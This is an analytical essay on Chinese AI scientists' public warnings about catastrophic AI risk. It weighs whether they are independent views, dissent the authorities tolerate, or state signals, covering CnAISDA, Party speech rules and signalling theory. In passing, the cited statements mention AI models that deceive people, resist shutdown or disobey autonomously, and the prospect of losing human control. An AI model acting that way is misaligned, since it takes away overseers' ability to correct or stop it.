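# Chinese scientists' warnings about catastrophic AI risk: independent views, tolerated dissent or state signals?

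## The scientists who warn and the system they work in

Several of China's best-known artificial intelligence researchers warn in public about catastrophic AI risk, the risk that AI causes mass death, a permanent loss of human control or human extinction. Most of them work at universities and laboratories that the state funds and the Chinese Communist Party oversees. China also restricts what people can say in public, so outsiders disagree about whether the scientists are giving their own opinions, voicing dissent that the authorities tolerate, or delivering a message that the authorities want heard.

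A briefing at the United Nations shows why the question is hard. On 18 July 2023, the Security Council held its first formal meeting on AI. Before speaking, the member states heard from Secretary-General António Guterres, Jack Clark of the American AI company Anthropic, and Zeng Yi, a professor at the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, the national research academy. Zeng told them there would be a "risk of AI replacing and causing the extinction of humankind" in both the short and long term. He gave two reasons in the full text, the International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance's *AI for the good of international peace and security* (2023). In the near term, people have found no way to protect themselves against AI that exploits human weaknesses. In the longer term, nobody has given a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) a practical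 reason to protect humankind, and doing so may take decades. He then proposed a comparatively small step, a Security Council working group in which experts would look for common ground.

China's ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke later, in the debate among member states. The United Nations' meeting record, *International Community Must Urgently Confront New Reality of Generative, Artificial Intelligence*, lists Zeng under "Briefings" and Zhang under "Statements". Zhang called AI a double-edged sword, asked for a balance between scientific development and security, and wanted developing countries to have equal access to the technology. He also warned of a "runaway wild horse" and wanted humans to keep a stop button within reach. That passage appears in *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that opposes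 the race to superintelligence. The UN's summary of Zhang's speech does not mention extinction.

Zeng, a state employee, told the Security Council that humanity might die out, while the ambassador said something milder in the same room. The next day Zeng's text ran in Global Times, an official newspaper from the publisher of People's Daily, the Party's main daily. These events are consistent with Zeng being either an independent scientist whom nobody chose to stop or one whom somebody had sent.

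At the World Peace Forum in Beijing on 4 July 2026, Zeng repeated his extinction warning almost word for word, and the news site Guancha made it the headline of its report, 观察者网's *曾毅：AI取代人类，并导致人类灭绝的风险一直存在* (2026). He had changed employers by then, and Guancha introduced him as a chair professor at Renmin University in Beijing. In January, People's Daily had still placed him at the academy's Institute of Automation, in 彭 and 曾's *为何全球关注超级人工智能* (2026), a dialogue between Zeng and one of the paper's commentators.

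### Eight speakers, and how far each one goes

The warnings vary in strength, and Zeng's is among the strongest. Andrew Yao's is close to it. Yao, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, is China's only winner of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. He told the 2024 World AI Conference in Shanghai that humans had found a way to create a new species many times more powerful than themselves, and that "if we don't do anything, we are going to be eliminated". *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025), which quotes the speech, is also the fullest account of who these scientists are. Also in 2024, Xi Jinping, the president and Party leader, sent Yao a public letter praising his scientific work. The speech and the letter do not seem to have interfered with each other, and in June 2025 Yao was warning that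 sufficiently intelligent models will deceive people.

Xue Lan, who heads Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, uses his strongest language when he writes with others. He, Yao and many foreign researchers wrote an article in the journal *Science* that warns of "an irreversible loss of human control over autonomous AI systems". Loss of control, there and below, means that people can no longer correct, limit or shut down an AI system. When Xue spoke for himself, on a panel with the US senator Bernie Sanders in April 2026, the complaint MIRI picked out was that existing international agreements on AI are too fragmented to work well. Zeng, on the same panel, said that nobody has a practical way to keep superintelligence safe enough to rule out catastrophe.

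*What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, from the newsletter Logogram, profiles three others who have had less attention abroad. One is Huang Tiejun, a Peking University professor who chairs the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-backed laboratory. As early as 2015 he wrote about a machine "superbrain", mostly with hope, though he added that "whether we'll encounter angels or devils remains to be seen". In 2023 he signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the largest models. He has since said that the answer to a sharp spear is a stronger shield, which is hard to reconcile with a pause.

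Zhang Bo, one of the founders of AI research in China, said at a 2022 internet conference in Wuzhen that "we have already lost control while machines' intelligence remains so rudimentary". He was talking about neural networks that behave unpredictably but that people could still switch off, and his main worry at the time was deepfake fraud. He is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells AI security products, so he has a commercial reason to stress these risks.

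Zhou Bowen directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which does some of China's best work on testing models for dangerous capabilities. He focuses on the imbalance between safety and capability. His "AI-45° Law" holds that the two should grow at the same rate, so that a graph of one against the other climbs at 45 degrees. Zhang Ya-Qin, a former Baidu executive now at Tsinghua, similarly called in November 2023 for developers to put 10% of capital into safety, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Is Taking Off in China. So Are Worries About Its Future* (2024). Both are requests for resources, which a person could make without believing that AI threatens human survival. Zhang Ya-Qin has gone further, however, by signing joint statements with Western scientists at the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which he and Yao helped to found.

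The eighth speaker, Fu Ying, is a former vice minister of foreign affairs rather than a scientist, and leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy. In a February 2025 article in the South China Morning Post, she raised the possible dangers of future AI systems and asked the leading AI powers to work together on them despite their rivalry. She closed by defending open-source models, in which Chinese companies are strong, against the Canadian scientist Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that openly releasing very powerful models could end in catastrophe.

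### Employee, adviser, official

People who quote these warnings often fail to distinguish three kinds of standing. The MIRI memo, which aims to show that China is willing to cooperate on AI, lists Zeng and Yao alongside Xi Jinping, the premier and the ambassador to the UN. Sceptics can make the same mistake and reach the opposite conclusion, that the warnings are propaganda because everyone on the state payroll speaks for the state. Logogram describes this suspicion as the idea of "a psyop to hoodwink the barbarians" and finds it unlikely.

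A state employee is paid by an institution that the state funds. This includes nearly every professor in China, as well as professors at French public universities. A government adviser sits on a committee or answers requests for advice, which the government can ignore. An official holds an office and can commit the state or speak for it. At the Security Council, Zhang Jun was an official, while Zeng was a state employee who served as an adviser in other settings. The posts listed below come mostly from Singer and colleagues and from Logogram.

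| Speaker | Main workplace | Other posts and honours | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng Yi | Chinese Academy of Sciences, then (by July 2026) Renmin University | National AI governance committee; head of the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance; former UN advisory body on AI | Employee and adviser |
| Andrew Yao | Tsinghua University | Academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; dean of Tsinghua's College of AI | Employee |
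| Xue Lan | Tsinghua University | Former chair of the national AI governance committee; outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet | Employee and adviser |
| Zhang Ya-Qin | Tsinghua University | Founding dean of the Institute for AI Industry Research; senior adviser to the International AI Safety Report | Employee |
| Huang Tiejun | Peking University | Chairman of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Employee |
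| Zhou Bowen | Shanghai AI Laboratory | Earlier career at IBM and the retailer JD.com | Head of a state-backed laboratory |
| Zhang Bo | Tsinghua University | Academician of the Chinese Academy of Sciences; national science prizes; former expert on a state robotics programme | Employee, former adviser |
| Fu Ying | Tsinghua University | Former vice minister of foreign affairs | Former official |

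"Academician" is an honour for scientific achievement and carries no government power. But the same scientist can be described in ways that suggest very different ties to the state. Reporting on the 2023 meeting, the South China Morning Post called Zeng the co-director of a China-UK research centre, which sounds much less like the Chinese state than "Chinese Academy of Sciences" does, though both descriptions were correct. In November 2026 he had another title, head of the AI committee of the World Internet Conference, an organisation that grew out of the Chinese government's annual internet summit in Wuzhen. The official outlet Guangming Online used that title in an interview, 邢's *乌镇声音｜曾毅：“安全这件事，鱼与熊掌可以兼得”* (2026), in which Zeng said that safety measures need not reduce a model's abilities.

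### What the Party directs

The party-state, meaning the Party and the government bodies it directs, influences these scientists first through their employers. Singer and colleagues write that university presidents are generally Party officials, which keeps research priorities in line with national goals. Each university also has a Party committee. In 2018 the investor Zhang Lei, a Renmin University alumnus, pledged 300 million yuan to a fund that Zeng's new school there shares with another institute. Yet the school's report to Zhang, in 中国人民大学教育基金会's *高瓴高礼教育发展基金项目执行报告* (2026), opens by placing its work under the "full leadership" (全面领导) of the university's Party committee and the guidance of Xi Jinping's thought. The Chinese Academy of Sciences answers to the State Council and has its own leading Party group.

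The Party's propaganda authorities supervise the press. Official media, such as People's Daily, the Party journal Qiushi, the news agency Xinhua and the English-language China Daily, belong to Party or government bodies, though they differ in authority. Commercial sites such as Guancha are privately owned but subject to the same censorship.

All this gives the Party control over appointments, budgets and priorities, but it does not mean that someone approves each lecture. Academics are also one of the main channels for passing policy ideas up to officials. Most Chinese think tanks that matter for AI belong to a ministry or a university. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology is part of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, while Xue's institute and Fu's centre are part of Tsinghua. Staff at these think tanks study foreign rules, draft recommendations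 for Chinese ones and host foreigners. Fu's centre has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security.

An expert committee is more formal. The national AI governance committee, which advises the Ministry of Science and Technology, published a set of ethical norms in 2021 while Xue was its chair. One of them is that AI should remain under human control at all times. The norms are not legally binding, but they put the idea into a ministry document two years before Zeng spoke in New York. Singer and colleagues call Xue, Yao and Fu "policy entrepreneurs", experts who work from inside or near government to get an issue adopted as policy. Experts in that position need officials to listen to them, which gives the state some influence over what they say. Their position also means that a professor may have written the first draft of an official statement about human control.

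### One word for safety and security

Translation adds a difficulty, because Chinese has one word, *anquan* (安全), for both safety and security. It covers accidents, attacks and threats to Party rule. In AI it can mean keeping a powerful system under human control, protecting a system from hackers, or stopping a chatbot from producing text that the censors forbid. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who writes a newsletter on Chinese AI, told Sixth Tone that readers of policy documents and industry papers are sometimes unsure which sense the writer means.

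China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to carry out *anquan* assessments, which Singer and colleagues report mainly screen for politically sensitive content. Chinese laboratories test models for harm to the national image, and some also test whether a model could help a user make dangerous chemicals. Both kinds of test count as *anquan* work. In July 2024 the Third Plenum, a meeting at which the Party leadership sets out its economic and social plans, adopted the goal of an AI *anquan* supervision system and listed it near pandemics and cybersecurity. The official explainer covered jobs, privacy and the norms of international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu province later wrote in People's Daily that the goal included research on keeping general-purpose large models controllable.

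A call for more AI *anquan* can therefore please both a censor and a researcher who fears extinction, so an outsider can learn very little about the speaker from it alone. Warnings that name the outcome, as Zeng's does, are the most useful as evidence. The Chinese in Guancha's headline is 人类灭绝, "human extinction", which no reader could mistake for content moderation.

### CnAISDA

The same ambiguity appears in descriptions of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), through which several of these speakers now deal with foreigners. Its website, as quoted in DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?*, refers to cooperation with "AI security research institutions around the world". Tsinghua University, describing the same mission, writes "AI safety research institutions".

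CnAISDA debuted in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. (MIRI's memo wrongly dates the founding to June.) Fu Ying presented it as China's counterpart to the AI safety institutes that Britain and the United States announced in 2023. Yao, Xue and Zeng are among its leading figures. Fu has been its most visible champion but is not on its website.

CnAISDA only partly resembles the British institute, which began with about £50 million a year and has more than 100 full-time staff, who test advanced models. When Singer and colleagues examined CnAISDA in mid-2025, they found no separate staff, research team or budget. Its website was only in English, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. CnAISDA is a network of existing institutions that represents China abroad on AI safety and advises the government at home. It does not test models itself, though some of its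 members do. The members include Tsinghua and Peking universities, the Beijing and Shanghai laboratories that Huang and Zhou lead, and two bodies under the industry ministry. One of these bodies, the China Center for Information Industry Development, has little record in AI safety. Singer and colleagues guess that it either provides administrative support or is there to argue for industrial development.

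CnAISDA's Chinese name translates as "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". It puts development before safety, in keeping with an official formula that pairs development with security, while the English name reverses the order. Singer and colleagues think the two orders may suit different audiences. The document that CnAISDA handed out in Paris also differs slightly between its Chinese and English versions. Both refer to AI systems that may pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humans", so the alarming phrase was not only for foreigners. But the English version calls for "early warning thresholds" for such systems, while the Chinese calls only for early warning.

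CnAISDA's relationship to the government is less clear. Tsinghua describes it as "representing China". Fu wrote that it was "established with government support", and Singer and colleagues find its leaders' claims of official backing credible. They could not determine which ministry gave the backing, but suggest it may have been the National Development and Reform Commission, the state's economic planning agency. DigiChina wrote only that the government "appears" to have put the body forward. A statement from CnAISDA probably carries more official weight than a lecture by Yao or Zeng and less than a speech by an ambassador, but its published structure doesn't show how much.

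## Independent view, tolerated dissent or state signal: what each would mean

Outsiders usually give these warnings one of three labels. An independent view is a warning that the speaker believes and makes without being asked. Tolerated dissent is speech against the official line that the authorities could stop but do not. A state signal is a statement that the authorities request, approve or use to tell an audience something about China's intentions.

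More than one of these labels can apply to the same warning, though people tend to argue as if only one could be right. "Independent view" refers to what the speaker believes and who had the idea. "Dissent" refers to how the warning compares with official policy, and "signal" mostly to what officials do with it, before or after anyone says it. If a professor believes a warning and volunteers it, and a ministry then quotes it abroad, it is both an independent view and a state-sanctioned signal.

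### Belief, permission and use

It is clearer to ask separately whether the speaker believes the warning, whether the authorities requested it or merely permitted it, and whether the state uses it. Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight combinations.

| Speaker believes it | Authorities | State uses it | What has happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Permitted it | No | A scientist speaks out and officials take no interest |
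| Yes | Permitted it | Yes | A sincere warning turns out to be useful to the state |
| Yes | Requested it | Yes | Officials pick a spokesman who already agrees |
| Yes | Requested it | No | Officials ask for an expert's opinion and shelve it |
| No | Permitted it | No | A scientist is after attention or prestige |
| No | Permitted it | Yes | A prestige-seeker's words happen to suit the state |
| No | Requested it | Yes | A mouthpiece delivers a message |
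| No | Requested it | No | Officials commission a message and then drop it |

Public argument is mostly about two of these cases, the scientist whom officials ignore and the mouthpiece. Sincere warnings that are also useful to the government get less attention. Singer and colleagues describe such a case in their study of CnAISDA, which draws on dozens of interviews. They credit the experts behind the association with "authentic concern" about advanced AI. They think the government backed it mainly to join global discussions, and they call the association a "passport" to them. If they are right, the experts and the government supported the association for different reasons, and neither had to deceive the other.

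From outside, that case is hard to tell apart from one in which officials pick a spokesman who already agrees with them. An official who needs someone to talk about AI risk in New York or Paris would sensibly choose a scientist who has talked about it for years. The official's request would then explain why the scientist attended, but the scientist would already have held the opinion.

Whether scientists believe their own warnings has to be judged from their records. Logogram acknowledges that some prominent people repeat messages on instruction, whether or not they agree. It also considers it plausible that some experts take up AI safety largely to place themselves in a global class of farsighted technologists, and suggests more suspicion when their engagement is recent and thin. By that standard, Huang Tiejun's concern looks more likely to be sincere, since he was writing about a machine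 "superbrain" in 2015, when the subject carried much less prestige. But his Beijing academy has not been a major producer of safety research, while Zhou Bowen, who came to the subject later, supports a great deal of it at the Shanghai AI Laboratory. An institution's spending is better evidence of its leader's beliefs than speeches are, though a chairman may not control the budget.

### What would count as dissent

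A warning is dissent only if it departs from the official line, and by late 2026 that line included much of what the scientists say. Xi Jinping told the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July 2026 that countries must refine "measures to forestall loss of control" and keep AI under human control at all times. In September TC260, the committee that sets China's cybersecurity and AI standards, wrote that AI had begun to show recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to make better AI systems, and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. The committee listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models, and covered industry reports of models that resisted shutdown. MIRI quotes both Xi and the committee.

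Earlier warnings are hard to classify as dissent because there was less of an official line to depart from. Gao Wen, a computer scientist who sits on several of the government's high-level advisory bodies, argued with his coauthors in a paper on artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most kinds of mental work) that without enough countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". According to the Carnegie Endowment (2024), it was at first unclear whether such concerns were getting beyond scientific research. Gao was also an insider, and when Carnegie wrote he was the only scientist who had led the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, in a study session on AI. According to Logogram, intellectuals have considerable leeway on subjects where the leadership has not yet settled its opinion. People who use that leeway aren't dissenting, because the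 leadership has no settled position for them to oppose.

The same statement can therefore move from one category to another even if the speaker's view hasn't changed. Zeng said almost the same thing about extinction in July 2023 and July 2026, but official language on loss of control became much more explicit between those dates.

A few statements do come closer to dissent:

- Zeng, like Huang, signed the 2023 pause letter. China's national plan, published in 2017, aims to make the country the world's primary centre of AI innovation by 2030, and a pause does not fit well with that. But the letter concerned models larger than OpenAI's GPT-4, so it would have held up American companies before Chinese ones.
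- Zhang Bo has said that machines cannot become intelligent if they completely obey human "control", and that people must give them some freedom and initiative. Taken literally, this contradicts the official demand that AI always remain under human control. He seems to have meant it as a point about engineering.
- Zeng talks about human extinction, and none of the Chinese officials whom MIRI quotes does. He goes further than they do, but in the same direction.

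"Tolerated dissent" is a poor description of most of the scientists' warnings. They are mostly about what AI might do to everyone, including the state, and they tend to end by asking for more government supervision. Lao Dongyan, a law professor at Tsinghua, instead objected to something the state was doing with AI. She criticised facial recognition in the Beijing subway and later a proposed national system of online identification. Wang (2026) reports in *The Missing Resistance in China's AI Debate* that the authorities deleted her posts and suspended her account, and that state media attacked her.

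### The policy entrepreneur

Several of the speakers better fit a fourth reading, the policy entrepreneur, who wants the state to use the warning. If Xi later says something similar, the entrepreneur has succeeded. An outsider who takes the similarity as proof that Xi's office wrote the warning has the direction of influence backwards.

Events in the months before CnAISDA appeared look like the work of people of this kind. Once Britain and the United States had AI safety institutes, several Chinese groups seem to have competed to become the counterpart. New institutions opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese safety institute. Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024. In September he showed an audience at the United Nations a slide with another name, close to the Chinese name that CnAISDA eventually took. CnAISDA did not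 officially debut until the following February. If the government had planned a message for foreigners, it would presumably have chosen who would deliver it first. But different ministries may have been backing different candidates, which would look just as disorganized from outside.

This reading makes the exact wording of a warning harder to interpret. An entrepreneur has a reason to say what officials are ready to hear, so a mild statement may come from someone who is privately very worried, or from someone who sees career opportunities in safety, a growing field with new institutes to run.

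### The argument from domestic audiences

The best-known argument against a deception campaign is Logogram's. Set out in steps, it runs:

1. A campaign to convince foreigners that China cares about AI safety has to reach foreigners.
2. Most of the essay's sources are in Chinese and on local platforms. Many are speeches at events in China with exclusively Chinese audiences, and nobody promoted them in English or in foreign media.
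3. Whatever their purpose, then, their main effect has been on Chinese opinion.
4. Deceiving foreigners is therefore an unlikely purpose.

The second step is weaker than it looks, because Logogram chose its three scientists partly for their low profile in Western media and so was bound to find speeches that foreign journalists had overlooked. The argument is less convincing for Zeng, who addressed the Security Council, or for Yao, who helps convene IDAIS.

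It is possible but far-fetched that speeches to Chinese audiences were propaganda aimed at foreigners. Foreign analysts read Chinese and trust a speech more when it seems meant for a domestic audience, so a clever propagandist might prefer to address one. But the campaign's organizers would have had to start years before ChatGPT, in obscure venues, and then wait for somebody to translate the speeches.

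The content of the speeches is, if anything, better evidence than the audience. Logogram finds the scientists' ideas often fuzzy and sometimes confused. Huang said in mid-2025 that the pause letter was the reason OpenAI had not yet released GPT-5, which is implausible because OpenAI had released several other major models in the meantime. His support for a pause is also hard to reconcile with his talk of stronger shields. People thinking aloud about a new subject do talk like this, while a propaganda office would probably have been more consistent.

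Even if the argument is right, it rules out only a campaign aimed at foreigners. Officials could still ask scientists to warn the Chinese public, for instance to prepare people for new regulation. Logogram itself points out that these experts are among the most authoritative voices on AI that an interested Chinese layperson will hear, and that they affect how the public will receive new policy. That influence might give a government reason to organise such warnings.

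### Promising signals or a diplomatic offensive

In 2026, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and two analysts at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, examined much the same activity and reached nearly opposite conclusions.

In a memo updated in October 2026, MIRI concludes from the accumulated statements of Chinese officials and scientists that China wants to coordinate on the dangers of AI. Since at least 2017, Chinese leaders and ministries have said they want international rules for AI. Xi and other senior figures have described dangers that no country can handle alone, and prominent scientists have described the same dangers in stronger terms. Some of MIRI's examples are fairly specific, such as Xi's public agreement with President Biden in November 2024 that AI should not control nuclear weapons.

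The scientists' warnings add less support for this conclusion than their place in the memo suggests. If Zeng and Yao speak for themselves, their warnings are evidence of scientific opinion in China but only weak evidence of what Xi would agree to. If they speak for the state, they repeat, with less authority, what Xi and the ambassador have already said. MIRI's case for official willingness therefore has to rest on the officials' own statements.

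Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, begin with two events a week apart. Xue and Zeng appeared by video on Senator Sanders's panel on Capitol Hill, where, in their account, the pair were "touting China's contributions to AI safety and cooperation". (Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent criticised Sanders for including scientists from China, as Semafor's *Sanders convenes US, Chinese scientists on AI* (2026) reported.) Then, on 5 May, a Chinese vice minister promoted China's role in AI governance at the United Nations. The argument from there goes as follows:

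1. Chinese AI rules contain the Party's political preferences. One standard, for example, makes developers sample 4,000 items from any body of training text and reject the source if more than 5% are "illegal and negative", a category that covers politically inconvenient material.
2. China promotes its approach through international standards bodies, agreements with groups of countries, and exports of data centres and networks.
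3. If other countries copy the rules, Chinese models will already comply, and American companies will have to censor, build separate versions or leave.
4. Beijing therefore gains even if its engagement is "more performative than substantive".

They recommend that the United States join the bodies that write the rules and compete there, which is quite different from refusing to talk.

This argument is about how the state uses Xue and Zeng's statements, so it can hold even if both men mean every word. Wong and Fedasiuk give no evidence about what the two believe or who suggested that they appear. They infer that the men have a role in a state effort because the state benefits and both are active in its governance work. But the fact that the state benefits from a warning is weak evidence that the warning came from the state. American chip companies benefit from warnings that China is catching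 up in AI, which doesn't show that they write all of those warnings. The mechanism Wong and Fedasiuk describe also involves data filters, registries and Huawei equipment, and a professor's fear of superintelligence does little to sell any of these. Their account does not include Zeng's bleak remark about superintelligence on the same panel, which MIRI selected.

The two accounts are largely compatible, since the scientists may be sincere while Beijing gains diplomatic credit from their warnings. The main disagreement is about what China would do if the United States offered a deal, and the scientists' sincerity doesn't settle that. Sceptics mentioned in ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?* expect Beijing to use talks as cover for complaints about American export controls, citing its record in arms control and military communication. At the two governments' 2024 AI talks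 in Geneva, Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. If the state had chosen the scientists to convey its concern, it would probably have given them a more prominent role there.

Sceptics can also point to covert activity. Rosen (2026), in *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, describes a report in which OpenAI said that China-linked influence operations were targeting American arguments about AI. This makes it more plausible that somebody in China wants to steer those arguments. But influence operations depend on hiding who is behind them, and Zeng gives his name and employer.

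### Does permission cost Beijing anything?

A government that plans to cheat can say the same things as one that does not, so political scientists usually judge whether a government's message is credible by looking for a "costly signal" that distinguishes the two. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder 2026) specifies that sending the signal must impose a loss on a dishonest government, but need not impose any on an honest one.

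The most relevant work on China is about street protests. The authorities let anti-American crowds protest in 1999, after NATO bombed the Chinese embassy in Yugoslavia, but stopped similar protests in 2001, after an American reconnaissance plane and a Chinese fighter collided. They tolerated anti-Japanese protests in 1985 and 2005 and banned them in 1990 and 1996. Jessica Chen Weiss explained the pattern in her dissertation, *Powerful Patriots* (2008), based on a year of fieldwork and more than 100 interviews, and then in an article on the two American crises, *Authoritarian Signaling, Mass Audiences, and Nationalist Protest in China* (2013).

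A nationalist protest can turn against the protesters' own government. Once it starts, other people see that protesting is safe and join, so it soon becomes much harder to stop. A government that lets a protest begin is therefore taking a risk. It also makes compromise more dangerous for itself, because the crowd may punish a retreat. Foreign diplomats can see this and conclude that the government means what it says. They then have a reason to give ground, provided they prefer the current leaders to whoever might replace them.

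Banning a protest, like allowing one, is informative because either choice has a political downside for the government. According to ChinaFile's *Powerful Patriots*, a summary of Weiss's later book on the subject, a government that represses nationalists gives up some political support at home, which reassures the other side that it wants cooperation.

Warnings about AI have almost none of these features. A professor on a conference panel does not gather a crowd, and officials can cancel the next lecture as easily as the first. Krosin and Shaver (2024), in *Media Freedom, Nationalist Protests, and Audience Costs*, model the danger in Weiss's theory as the probability that an anti-foreign protest turns against the regime, which rises with the protest's size. For eight academics, that probability is close to zero. A professor's speech also does not commit the government to anything, since a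 spokesman can always call it a private opinion.

Allowing the warnings has a small drawback for Beijing, which wants people to adopt AI quickly, because frightening them could slow adoption. But a few alarming speeches do not appear to have done much damage. In a survey of 47 countries by the accounting firm KPMG, which Wang cites, 69% of Chinese respondents said that AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35% of Americans. Permission to warn is therefore evidence only that the authorities don't object enough to stop the warnings, and it tells us very little about whether China would accept limits on its own AI.

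In Weiss's cases, Beijing permitted protests to show that it would not back down. If the scientists' warnings are a signal, they are meant to reassure, which Yoder argues is systematically harder. A rising power has reason to seem cooperative while others can still constrain it, whatever it plans to do later. Convincing gestures often leave even an honest government more exposed, so honest governments hesitate to make them. The audience may also not know the motive behind a friendly gesture. Support for AI safety might come from fear of losing control of AI, a wish for influence in developing countries, or hope of relief from export controls, and Washington wants to know whether it comes from the first.

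Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) sorts costly signals in AI into four kinds, any of which Beijing could use if it wanted to be believed. A government can tie its hands with public commitments that would be embarrassing to break. It can sink money into licensing systems or facilities for testing models. It can take on recurring costs, such as continuing checks on how data centres use their chips. Or it can pay up front for something that may earn the money back, such as models whose workings people can interpret. Xi's statements on human control tie his hands a little, but he isn't bound by Zeng's.

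CnAISDA would be stronger evidence of official support if the state funded it. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written after the Shanghai conference of July 2025, reports that a representative of the National Development and Reform Commission had publicly confirmed the government's backing for the association, but that it still had no budget or dedicated staff. Companies had renewed their voluntary safety commitments under its name, but DeepSeek, which had signed the earlier version, had not. None of the Chinese companies that signed the international commitments at the 2024 Seoul summit had fulfilled them, and compliance elsewhere was patchy too. The commentary proposes domestic action as the real test of China's seriousness, and Yoder's condition implies the same test.

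### A worked example with assumed numbers

An outsider can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a single fact should change their opinion about who started a warning. They start with the odds between two explanations and multiply them by a likelihood ratio for each new fact. This ratio is the fact's probability under the first explanation divided by its probability under the second.

Suppose a Chinese scientist warns about catastrophic AI risk, and an outsider thinks the scientist and the state are equally likely to have initiated the warning, so the odds are 1 to 1. The numbers that follow are invented.

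The outsider learns that the scientist spoke only to a domestic audience. If this is true of 60% of the warnings that scientists initiate and 30% of those that the state initiates, the odds that the scientist initiated this warning double from even to 2 to 1, a probability of 67%.

Next the outsider learns that People's Daily published the warning, as it did with Zeng's in January 2026. Suppose the newspaper prints 10% of the warnings that scientists initiate and 30% of those that the state initiates. The ratio is one third, so the odds that a scientist initiated the warning fall to 2 to 3, a probability of 40%. After two seemingly informative facts, the outsider's estimate is close to where it started.

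Changing the assumptions changes the answer a good deal:

| Assumption | Starting odds (scientist to state) | Ratio for domestic audience | Ratio for People's Daily | Probability that the scientist started it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As above | 1 to 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 40% |
| The state often targets Chinese audiences (50% of the time) | 1 to 1 | 1.2 | 1/3 | 29% |
| The paper prints scientists' own warnings more readily (20%) | 1 to 1 | 2 | 2/3 | 57% |
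| A suspicious outsider | 1 to 3 | 2 | 1/3 | 18% |
| A trusting outsider | 3 to 1 | 2 | 1/3 | 67% |

The calculation so far also wrongly treats the two facts as independent. The Party uses People's Daily to talk to the Chinese public, so a state-initiated warning aimed at that public is especially likely to appear there. Suppose that 60% of such warnings do, while the figure for scientists' own domestic warnings stays at 10%. Once the outsider knows that the audience was domestic, the right ratio for People's Daily is one sixth. The odds become 1 to 3, and the probability drops from 40% to 25%. The domestic audience is weaker evidence for the scientist than it first seemed, because a state campaign through People's Daily would have a domestic audience anyway.

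Counting copies as separate evidence is a cruder version of the same error. If two other official outlets reprint the article and the outsider multiplies the odds by one third each time, the original 40% falls to about 7%. But if the editors were following People's Daily, the reprints reflect a single decision and add almost no evidence. Likewise, a scientist who gives the same talk in ten Chinese cities has not supplied ten independent pieces of evidence of sincerity. Multiplying by 2 for each city would turn even odds into more than 1,000 to 1.

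Nobody has measured any of these probabilities. The most useful one to know would be how often People's Daily prints warnings that no official asked for, since changing that figure from 10% to 20% raised the answer from 40% to 57%. The calculation concerns only who started the warning, and the scientist may fully believe it whether the answer is 25% or 57%.

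## What limits a Chinese scientist's speech, and how much room is left

How much a warning reveals depends partly on what else the scientist could safely have said. Scientists presumably say what they think about AI when they are free to say anything, but may pick the least bad option when very few are safe. Latitude is the range of things a person can say in public without being blocked or punished. Several bodies set the limits of that latitude for a professor at a Chinese state university, and some of their rules do not apply to every scientist.

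| Constraint | Who applies it | To whom | What can happen to a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party discipline rules | Party committees and discipline inspectors | Party members only | Five penalties, from a warning to expulsion |
| Conduct rules for university teachers | The university, under its Party committee | Teaching staff | No promotions or grants for at least 24 months; at worst, dismissal |
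| Academicians' code and charter | Chinese Academy of Sciences | Its academicians | Pressure to give up the title, or loss of it |
| Travel approval | Employers and government agencies | Party members, prominent university researchers and, since 2026, key AI staff at private firms | No trip; Party penalties for members who go anyway |
| Consent to interviews | The employer | Staff whom foreign journalists approach | No interview |
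| Online censorship | Internet platforms, on government orders | Everybody | Deleted posts, a suspended account |

### "Improper discussion"

The best-known speech offence in the Party's rules is *wangyi* (妄议), usually translated as "improper discussion". The CPC Central Committee (2023) kept it in its revised disciplinary regulations, which took effect on 1 January 2024, according to *Communist Party of China tightens screws with revised disciplinary rules* (Yang, 2023). Article 51 applies to members who improperly discuss the central leadership's major policies and damage the Party's unity, whether online, in print, in a lecture or at a forum. A mild case brings a warning, which blocks promotion within the Party for a year. More serious cases can lead to removal from Party posts, probation or expulsion.

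The regulations do not define "improper", so the people handling a case decide what it means. Expertise is not a reliable defence. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the authorities had detained Zhu Hengpeng, a senior economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, after he criticised Xi's handling of the economy in a private chat group.

The same article covers anyone who publishes the offending remarks or helps make them possible. For those responsible, the lightest formal penalty is a serious warning, one step above the speaker's lightest penalty. Under Article 75, officials in leading posts can also get into trouble for failing to report or resist wrong political views. A conference organiser or a dean therefore has personal reasons to be more cautious than the professor on stage.

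Speech abroad carries heavier penalties. Article 73 covers Party members whose words or conduct in dealings with foreigners have a very bad political effect and harm the dignity or interests of the Party and the country. The lightest penalty is removal from Party posts. A member who publicly opposes the Party and government while abroad faces expulsion under Article 72. Article 60 punishes those responsible for taking a public position, without authority, on major policy questions that the central leadership should decide. A laboratory that announced its own terms for an international pause in AI development might be at risk under that article.

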